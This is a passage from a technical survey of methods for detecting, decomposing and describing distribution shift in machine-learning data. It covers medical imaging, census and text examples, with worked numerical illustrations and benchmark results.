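The separate network is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from unlabelled images. Its features capture much that is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so they are sensitive to changes that the classifier ignores. When the researchers changed the proportion of women in chest X-ray data, tests on the classifier's outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts, while tests on the self-supervised features detected 85% on average with only 250 test images. Tests on the outputs were better at detecting changes in prevalence, where the feature tests detected fewer than half of the shifts.

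The researchers created shifts by resampling test images from four datasets. They repeated each experiment 200 times and counted how often the method identified the right type of shift. It correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. For changes in the mix of scanners or image sources, it was right 89% of the time with 500 images (for mammograms, 250 examinations of four images each). The results for 1,000 images show that mixed shifts were harder to identify.

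| Dataset and task | Change combined with a prevalence shift | Correctly identified as mixed |
|---|---|---|
| RSNA chest X-rays, pneumonia | proportion of women | 97% |
| PadChest chest X-rays, pneumonia | proportion of women | 75% |
| PadChest chest X-rays, pneumonia | mix of two scanners | 77% |
| EMBED mammograms, breast density | mix of six scanners | 79% |
| RETINA photographs, diabetic retinopathy | mix of three collections | 100% |

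On data without a shift, the false alarm rate was close to 5%, except in the output tests on mammograms, where it was higher. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute the excess to chance differences between small samples in an unbalanced task, but a valid test already allows for such differences. A more likely cause is that the KS formula treats the four images in each examination as independent.

The method identifies prevalence shift when it finds no other difference, so it will report prevalence shift alone if a change in the images is too faint for the feature test to detect.

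The method can also go wrong when a scanner changes the classifier's outputs just as an epidemic would. Step 2 then gives a wrong prevalence, and resampling to match it may remove the difference in outputs. The method would report a mixed shift, and the hospital might recalibrate for an epidemic that had not happened.

Resampling by label favours the method in the experiments because it keeps the distribution of images within each diagnosis the same, as label shift requires, whereas a real outbreak may bring milder or more severe cases. The method cannot identify concept shift. It also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, so the researchers suggest adding records such as patients' ages.

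### Testing each factor with labels

DetectShift, which Maia Polo and colleagues built on the KL identity given earlier, can test for concept shift because it uses labels from the target data. It tests five null hypotheses, each stating that one of these distributions is the same in the source and target data: p(x, y), p(x), p(y), p(x|y) or p(y|x). Only the test of p(x) works without target labels. The test of p(y) needs labels but not inputs, and the other three need inputs paired with their labels.

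The analyst measures the shifts by training three domain classifiers: one on inputs and labels together, one on inputs alone and one on labels alone. Each classifier's odds that an example comes from the target data, adjusted for the sample sizes, estimate the ratio of the target density to the source density. The average logarithm of this ratio over held-out target examples estimates the KL divergence. Subtracting the divergence for p(x) from the divergence for p(x, y) gives the shift in p(y|x), and subtracting the divergence for p(y) instead gives the shift in p(x|y). If the estimates are 0.20 for p(x, y), 0.15 for p(x) and 0.02 for p(y), the shift in p(y|x) is 0.05 and the shift in p(x|y) is 0.18. All five numbers are on the same scale, so the analyst can see that most of this shift is in the inputs.

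If p(x) has changed and the test of p(y|x) detects no change, covariate shift is a plausible diagnosis, but with few target labels the test may lack power. To make better use of scarce labels, Maia Polo and colleagues suggest first training a domain classifier on the plentiful unlabelled inputs. The analyst then trains a second classifier on that classifier's score and the labels, using the score in place of the whole image.

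The divergences are finite only if every combination of input and label in the target data could also occur in the source data. The earlier example of new diagnostic criteria violates this condition, because no faint opacity counted as pneumonia before and all of them do now. The true divergence is infinite, so any finite estimate reflects the domain classifier more than the size of the shift. The test could still correctly detect the shift, since the new combinations are easy to recognise.

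### Splitting a loss of accuracy

As noted earlier, the size of a shift is a poor guide to its harm. To compare how much accuracy the changes in p(x) and p(y|x) cost, let L_p(x) be the model's average loss on input x under the source relation between input and label, and L_q(x) its average loss under the target relation. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* gives the standard split:

R_T − R_S = (E_q[L_p(x)] − E_p[L_p(x)]) + E_q[L_q(x) − L_p(x)]

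The first part is the loss of accuracy from changing the inputs while keeping the old relation, and the second is the further loss from then changing the relation. Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, and patients within each group are otherwise alike.

| | Outpatients | Inpatients | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source data | 80% | 20% | |
| Error rate in source data | 4% | 10% | 5.2% |
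| Share of target data | 60% | 40% | |
| Error rate in target data | 5% | 20% | 11.0% |

The error has risen by 5.8 points. The error would have been 0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 10% = 6.4% with the new mix of patients and the old error rates. The change in inputs therefore accounts for 1.2 points, and the change in p(y|x) accounts for the other 4.6.

These shares depend on which change is made first. With the old mix and the new error rates, the overall error would be 8%. Changing the relation first therefore adds 2.8 points, and changing the mix afterwards adds 3.0. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values from game theory, which average each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here the averages are 2.1 points for the mix and 3.7 for the relation.

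If the hospital also starts to treat newborns, who do not appear in the source data, there is no source error rate for them and the formula breaks down. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, solve this by comparing the two relations only on inputs that both datasets contain. They define a shared distribution

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

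and split the loss into three steps, from the source inputs to the shared ones, from the old relation to the new one on the shared inputs, and from the shared inputs to the target ones. In the two-group example, the shared mix is 72% outpatients and 28% inpatients, and the three steps add 0.5, 3.5 and 1.8 points. Newborns would have no weight in the shared distribution, so their errors would count in the last step.

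The remedy depends on which step is large. A large first step means the target data contain more of the hard cases already present in the source data, so reweighting may be enough. A large middle step calls for new labels or features, and a large last step calls for examples of the unfamiliar inputs. Cai and colleagues add that the division between the first and last steps is partly arbitrary.

The method needs enough labelled target data to measure the error, but less than it would take to train a new model. It uses a domain classifier to reweight each sample to resemble the shared distribution, so a poor classifier can distort the split of the accuracy loss.

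Cai and colleagues tested these diagnoses on census data by predicting whether people have jobs:

- A model trained in West Virginia without data on education was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. The method attributed much of the loss to p(y|x). Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.
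- A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. The last step accounted for most of the loss, and training on people of all ages raised the accuracy to 73%.
- When the training data included all ages but too many young people, the first step was larger. Reweighting raised the accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The first case shows that a loss of accuracy attributed to p(y|x) can occur even when the causes of the outcome work the same way in both places. Education affects employment in both states, but if the model's inputs leave out education, employment rates differ between the states among people with the same inputs.

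The same problem arises with images, for which Cai and colleagues replace x with features from a neural network. They studied satellite photographs taken before 2013 and from 2016 onwards, using a training method designed to make the features from the two periods hard to tell apart. This method reduced the loss of accuracy attributed to a shift in the features, but increased the loss attributed to a change in the relation between features and labels. The model was no more accurate on the new photographs than one trained in the usual way. Both models were given the same photographs, so the share of the loss attributed to each cause depended on the features as well as on the shift.

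For tabular data, the loss of accuracy can be split more finely. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) separates the effects of changes in baseline variables, in the other inputs given the baseline variables, and in the outcome given both. It then divides the last two effects among subsets of variables. With age as the baseline variable, for example, an analyst could separate the effect of older patients from the effect of different blood test results at a given age.

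### Which features explain concept shift

SGShift, which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, introduce, looks for a few features that can correct the model on the target data. It keeps the source model fixed and adds a correction. For a yes-or-no label, this gives

log-odds on target data = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_K x_K

where h(x) is the source model's log-odds. The method fits the coefficients δ to labelled target examples, with a penalty that sets most of them to exactly zero. The features with nonzero coefficients are the explanation. If the coefficient for respiratory failure is −0.7, patients with that condition now have about half the odds of hospitalisation that the source model would give them.

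A version called SGShift-K guards against selecting features by chance. It creates a "knockoff" of every feature, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no link of its own to the label. It selects a real feature only if that feature is more useful than its knockoff.

Lyu and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets, using simulated labels so they knew which features had changed. The score below is the probability that the method ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one when the source model is a different type from the model that generated the labels. In the dense simulations, more than 60% of the features had changed.

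| Dataset | Best rival, few changes | SGShift-K, few changes | Best rival, dense | SGShift-K, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisation | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Hospital expenses | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

SGShift assumes that a few features are enough to correct the model, but its ranking was still useful when this was false. The basic version without knockoffs was less robust, and on the dense COVID-19 data it scored 0.76, slightly below the best rival. On the hospital expenses data, SGShift-K found more than half of the changed features with only 100 labelled target examples, at a false positive rate of 5%. The simulations probably favour SGShift somewhat, because they changed the labels by adding a term to the model's output, and SGShift corrects the model in the same way.

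More seriously, SGShift can mistake an error in the source model for a change in p(y|x). Suppose the risk of a disease rises steeply after age 60, but the source data contain few older patients and the model has learned a gentle slope. If the target data contain many older patients, SGShift will select age even though p(y|x) has not changed. The SGShift-A version fits a second correction, shared by both datasets, to absorb such errors, but it can learn little about ages that are rare in the source data.

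On the real labels of the three datasets, corrections using fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, so Lyu and colleagues conclude that covariate shift alone cannot explain the losses. They also say the reweighting probably had too little data to work well, which weakens that conclusion.

Respiratory failure was the highest-ranked feature in the comparison of hospitalisation before and after the Omicron variant of COVID-19, and its coefficient was negative. The negative coefficient agrees with clinical evidence that Omicron caused less severe lung disease. Lyu and colleagues caution that the method finds differences in prediction, not causes.

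### Explaining a sparse shift without target labels

Besides searching for the smallest set of shifted features, *Entropic Projection Alignment* estimates the loss of accuracy from unlabelled target data. It weights the source examples so that chosen averages match those of the target data. Many sets of weights could do this, so it picks the one that keeps the weighted data closest to the original source distribution in KL divergence. The model's error on the weighted source data is then the estimate of its error on the target data.

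The method matches a ten-bin histogram for each feature and for the model's predictions, because matching means alone can miss a shift. For example, if half of the source values are −1 and half are +1, while half of the target values are −2 and half are +2, the means are already equal and matching them would change nothing.

To identify the responsible features, the method assumes a sparse joint shift, meaning that the distribution of all the other features, given the label and a few features, is the same as before. For example, a hospital may have older patients and more pneumonia, while the distribution of blood pressure at each age and diagnosis stays the same. If every feature has changed a little in its own way, no small set explains the shift, but the method will still return the set that fits best.

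In simulated sparse joint shifts that raised the model's error by 27 to 34 points, the estimated error was off by 6.4 points on average, compared with 22.2 for the best alternative. This accuracy also depends on the assumption that a single model could do well on both datasets. The new diagnostic criteria violate that assumption, because any classifier must be wrong about the 6% of X-rays with faint opacities under one set of criteria or the other. The X-rays themselves have not changed, so the weights stay equal and the estimated error stays at zero, while the true error is 6%. This six-point gap is the largest that the paper's error bound allows in this case.

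### Comparing how the model uses its inputs

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) look for changes in how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions. They measure these contributions with Shapley values. The Shapley values for an input add up to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction. For a simple linear model, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

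The earlier classifier that averages the haze in two lungs is a linear model with a coefficient of 0.5 for each lung. In the source data, a patient with average haze has 0.4 in each lung, so both contributions are zero. After the shift, the same patient has 0.8 in one lung and none in the other, so the contributions are +0.2 and −0.2. They sum to zero, so the prediction doesn't change, but a test on the contributions can detect the change in the data.

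The method computes the contributions for held-out source data and target data, then trains a domain classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier is linear, so its coefficients show which features' contributions have changed. A shift in a feature that the model does not use does not change the contributions, so the method correctly ignores it.

Mougan and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether people commute for more than 20 minutes. They trained the model on 2014 data from California and ran it on 2018 US census data. California's 2018 data differed least from the training data and Puerto Rico's differed most, with citizenship status as the most important feature.

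The method needs no target labels, but it describes only how the model responds to its inputs. An alarm does not mean that the predictions have become worse. Mougan and colleagues say the method cannot detect concept shift. They tested it only on tabular data and left open whether it would work for images or text.

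## How can a shift be described in terms a person can check?

Someone given a list of shifted features or a ranking of examples still has to work out what has happened. A statement such as "blood pressure is 20 points higher among older patients" describes the change directly, and a doctor can check it against the records. To produce such statements, an analyst can work out how the source data would have to move to become the target data, or test descriptions proposed by a language model.

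### Moving the source data onto the target data

Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, explain a shift with a transport map, a rule that moves each source point so that the moved points roughly follow the target distribution. The simplest map adds the difference in means to every point. Many other maps would fit, so they start from optimal transport, which moves the points as little as possible overall. The result can still be too complicated to read, because each point may move differently. They therefore restrict the map in one of two ways:

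- A k-sparse map changes at most k features, those with the largest differences in means. It either moves every point by the same amount or moves each point along those features as optimal transport would.
- A k-cluster map divides the data into k groups and moves each group by its own fixed amount. The method first pairs source points with target points by optimal transport, then clusters the pairs. Clustering the two samples separately could match groups that do not belong together.

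A larger k usually gives a better fit but a longer explanation. To help users choose, Kulinski and Inouye measure the share of the shift that a map explains:

1 − W²(moved source, target) / W²(source, target)

Here W² is the average squared distance that optimal transport moves the points. The measure is 0 for a map that moves nothing and 1 for one that fits perfectly.

Suppose half of a hospital's source patients are 30 years old with a blood pressure of 120, and the other half are 70 with a blood pressure of 140. In the target data, half are 35 with a blood pressure of 120, and half are 75 with a blood pressure of 160. The younger group has moved a squared distance of 25 and the older group 425, so W², the average of the two, is 225.

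| Map | Explanation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, same move for everyone | Blood pressure is 10 higher | 44% |
| Two features, same move for everyone | Patients are 5 years older, and blood pressure is 10 higher | 56% |
| One feature, a separate move for each patient | Blood pressure is 20 higher in older patients and the same in younger ones | 89% |
| Two clusters | Both groups are 5 years older, and blood pressure is 20 higher in the older group | 100% |

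The first two explanations are correct about the averages, but neither group's blood pressure has risen by 10.

The choice of units also affects the result. If the table gave age in months, the difference in mean age would be 60, and the one-feature map would use age instead of blood pressure and explain 95% of the shift. Rescaling the features to the same standard deviation avoids this dependence on units.

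A map can explain a high share of the difference between two samples that differ only by chance. With as many clusters as patients, it would move every source patient exactly onto a target patient and explain 100%. As with DataFix, it makes sense to run a two-sample test first to check for a real shift.

Kulinski and Inouye tried a four-cluster map on 1994 US census data, with men as the source and women as the target. On average, women were 20 percentage points less likely to earn over $50,000 a year. The largest gap in the map was among middle-aged people with a bachelor's degree, where the share earning that much fell from nearly 100% for men to 38% for women. The method used income to form the clusters, so it could put high earners in a group of their own, and the first figure does not mean that nearly all male graduates earned over $50,000.

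Text is harder to summarise this way. In a comparison of online comments about women and about men, the difference in means covered about 30,000 words. A sparse map that added "man" and "men" and removed "woman" explained 11% of the shift when it could change each comment differently, and 3% when it changed every comment in the same way. Ten words explained at most 17%, so a list short enough to read left out most of the shift.

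For images, Kulinski and Inouye show before-and-after pairs instead of a list of pixels. They trained an image generator to redraw tissue images from each of five hospitals in the style of the others. The pairs showed that each hospital's stain has its own typical colour and depth, which was hard to see from unpaired images. But such pairs reveal only the changes the generator has learned to make. In photographs of celebrities, for example, a generator could fail to turn people with hats into bald people.

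A transport map describes how two datasets differ, but not what caused the difference. In the example, the cause may be that the hospital opened a clinic for people with high blood pressure.

In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) object that this method handles only mean shifts between clusters and requires samples of equal size. The first objection applies to the cluster maps but not to sparse maps that move each point separately. Drawing equal samples would meet the second. Their own toolkit mostly explains differences through examples. One tool compares the neighbourhoods of typical examples, which can show that one dataset has fewer cases of a certain kind. Another finds which examples to remove so that each feature matters about equally for prediction in both datasets. For text, a language model creates readable attributes for comparing the documents.

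### Proposing a description, then testing it

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, generate descriptions in words. A language model could not read thousands of documents at once, so their system proposes statements from a few examples and tests them on many more:

1. Train a domain classifier and use it to find texts that are typical of each sample.
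2. Show GPT-3 five texts from each sample and ask it to complete a sentence about how they differ. Repeat with other texts until there are 60 candidate statements.
3. Draw 400 random pairs, each with one text from either sample. For each pair and statement, ask a second model whether the statement is truer of the target text, then ask again with the texts swapped.
4. Rank the statements by how often the answers point to the target text, and report the top five.

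A useless statement scores about 0.5 in step 4, and one that always separates the samples scores 1.

The system was tested on 54 text-classification tasks for which people had already described the difference between the classes. Its best version produced a description close to a human one in 76% of tasks, counting near misses such as "is about sports team" for "is about sports". The meaning was mostly the same in 57% of tasks. A smaller GPT-3 model with no extra training and no second model to check its statements produced a close description in only 7%.

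The system also described known shifts between datasets. Given two collections of sentence pairs, it returned "describes a picture" for the one that came from image captions.

*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces VisDiff, which does the same for images. One model captions 20 images from each set, and GPT-4 uses the captions to propose statements of how the sets differ. CLIP then measures how well each statement matches every image in both sets. VisDiff ranks the statements by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen target image matches the statement better than a randomly chosen reference image does.

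The benchmark for VisDiff has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. Web searches supplied 150 pairs, which span three levels of difficulty, and the other 37 came from existing collections of altered or unusual images. GPT-4 scored each statement 1 if it matched the known difference, 0.5 if it partly matched, and 0 otherwise. On the easy web pairs, the top-ranked statement averaged 0.88. On the hard ones, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in similar surroundings, it averaged 0.61, and the best of the top five averaged 0.80.

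### Newer results on images

*ImageSet2Text* (2025) builds a graph of concepts for each image set before comparing the sets. It outperformed VisDiff in five of six comparisons on the web pairs. When the researchers asked for 30 differences at once, the later ones became meaningless, so they asked for 15 at a time.

Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, adapted VisDiff to street scenes. A full street scene contains too many objects to compare easily, so they compared cut-outs of single objects, such as pedestrians. They used only models with publicly available weights. The table compares their two-stage method with a single model that is given 100 images from each set and both proposes and ranks the differences.

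| Source of the image sets | Two stages, top statement | Two stages, best of five | One stage, top statement | One stage, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Driving data, sorted by human annotations | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Driving data, sorted by CLIP | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

A language model graded these answers too. On more than 1,000 answers to the VisDiff benchmark, it gave the same grade as a person 80% of the time.

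Real shifts are usually less clear-cut than the pairs in a benchmark. When Truetsch and colleagues mixed unrelated images into the sets, scores held steady until these made up about half the images, then fell rapidly. No method could reliably describe very rare differences.

A better language model would solve only part of this problem. The two-stage method proposes statements from three random draws of 20 images per set. If a new feature appears in 1% of the target images, all 60 sampled target images will lack it 55% of the time. One of the driving datasets has 42 ambulances among 784,444 vehicles, so a random draw of 60 vehicles would include an ambulance about 0.3% of the time. Even a correct statement about a feature in 1% of target images and no reference images would raise the AUROC only from 0.5 to about 0.505. Searching within clusters or known groups first would make such a feature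 less rare.

In one example, they compared pedestrians in Singapore with pedestrians in Boston. Five of the top eight statements concerned construction work, which could matter to a company moving its self-driving cars from Boston to Singapore. They judged all eight correct using the dataset's annotations and outside statistics. Some of this evidence was indirect. For example, Singapore's higher average temperature makes it plausible that more people wear T-shirts there, but counting T-shirts would be a better check.

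### Counting concepts with sparse autoencoders

Another approach starts from a long list of concepts and counts how often each one appears in the data. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's internal numbers into a much larger set of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Each number in the larger set, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

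Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, pass every document through one language model and record which of about 61,500 labelled features are active. They rank the features by how much their frequency differs between the datasets. For unlabelled data, they rewrite the labels of the top 200 features and have a language model summarise these labels in at most ten statements. Another model checks each statement against every document.

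The method was tested on two datasets with known differences, one in film genre and the other in tone of voice. The best match among its top five features scored 0.75 on average for genre and 0.8 for tone. When comparing answers from different chatbots, the method found larger confirmed differences than language models working alone, which cost two to eight times as much to use. For example, it found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

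A related method by Movva and colleagues first picks the features that best predict a chosen outcome, then has a language model describe them in words. If the outcome is whether a document comes from the source or target sample, the method describes a shift. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends the method to account for variables the researcher already knows about. A hospital that knows its patients are older than before could then look for changes in its reports that age does not explain.

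### What the proposer cannot name

A method can describe a shift only in terms of the concepts available to it. If every image is captioned "a chest X-ray", a model that reads only the captions will never propose that the new images have faint stripes. A sparse autoencoder's concepts likewise depend on its training data. Jiang and colleagues found no labels for about 4,000 of their autoencoder's 65,536 features, possibly because its supplier had removed many that concerned harmful content. If so, the method could miss a rise in harmful requests.

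Failing to find a description is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If a two-sample test flags a difference but no statement separates the samples, the analyst should try a different proposer or look at the highest-ranked examples.

### True differences that do not matter

A correct description may be irrelevant to the user's question. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. They tested this on artificial pairs of text collections that differed in two ways, only one of which was relevant. For example, the user might ask about topic when one collection was mostly about sports and entirely in English, and the other mostly about art and entirely in French. Stating the goal raised accuracy by 12% on these pairs and led to 31% more relevant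 proposals on real problems.

A relevant difference may still not explain a loss of accuracy. ImageNetV2 is a set of photographs collected to match ImageNet, a standard collection, yet classifiers are 11 to 14 points less accurate on it. VisDiff's top description of the newer set was "photos taken from Instagram", and several of its descriptions of individual classes mention people. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the growth of social media may help explain the loss. In a separate check on ImageNet, they found that two classifiers were 2.7 and 3.6 points less accurate on images with people than on images without. Even if the share of images with people had risen from none to all, gaps of that size would account for at most about a third of the loss.

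The strongest check is to change only the feature in question. The 2022 system described spam messages in a standard dataset as having more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues then took a classifier trained on that dataset and ran it on ten of their own messages with links. It marked all ten as spam, but when the researchers removed the links, it marked none as spam.

### Testing many descriptions

A search through many statements, like a search through many subgroups, must guard against chance findings. VisDiff tests each proposal at the 5% level, so an average of three out of 60 useless statements would pass. The goal-driven system uses a 0.1% level, so the average would be 0.06. Even at the 0.1% level, testing 61,500 unchanged autoencoder features would produce about 60 false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining a large set of concepts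 with statistical methods for testing many hypotheses at once.

The single-model method of Truetsch and colleagues can produce a convincing description of a difference that doesn't exist. When they shuffled the images so that the two sets no longer differed, the method still reported the original difference 35% of the time, probably because it could distinguish the two kinds of image within the mixture. The two-stage method rarely made this mistake because it scores each statement on all the images.

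Scoring a statement on more data differs from testing it on new data. The 400 pairs in the 2022 system, for example, came from the same data that supplied the proposals. The goal-driven project kept half of each text collection for validation by people. A hospital could likewise hold back half of its radiology reports and test its ten best statements on them, each at a level of 0.5%. Suppose "mentions a portable scanner" is true of 50 of the 500 source reports and 85 of the 500 target reports in that half. The p-value is about 0.001, so the difference is significant at that level.

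Dunlap and colleagues compared two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, proposing differences from one collection of prompts and testing them on another. The newer version's "vibrant contrasting colors" also appeared with the second collection, and they confirmed the finding by measuring colour saturation directly.

Testing on new data does not correct for a verifier that makes different mistakes on the two samples. Suppose a model checks the statement "the lungs look hazy" and wrongly marks it as true for 5% of sharp X-rays of clear lungs and 15% of blurred ones. If a new scanner blurs every image, the model will report haze in about 15% of healthy patients instead of 5% in every new batch, though their lungs have not changed. *Position* (2025) points out that once a method has identified a concept, people can label the data for it directly. A radiologist could label a random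 sample of X-rays from each scanner for haze, without being told which scanner took them, and compare the results with the model's answers.
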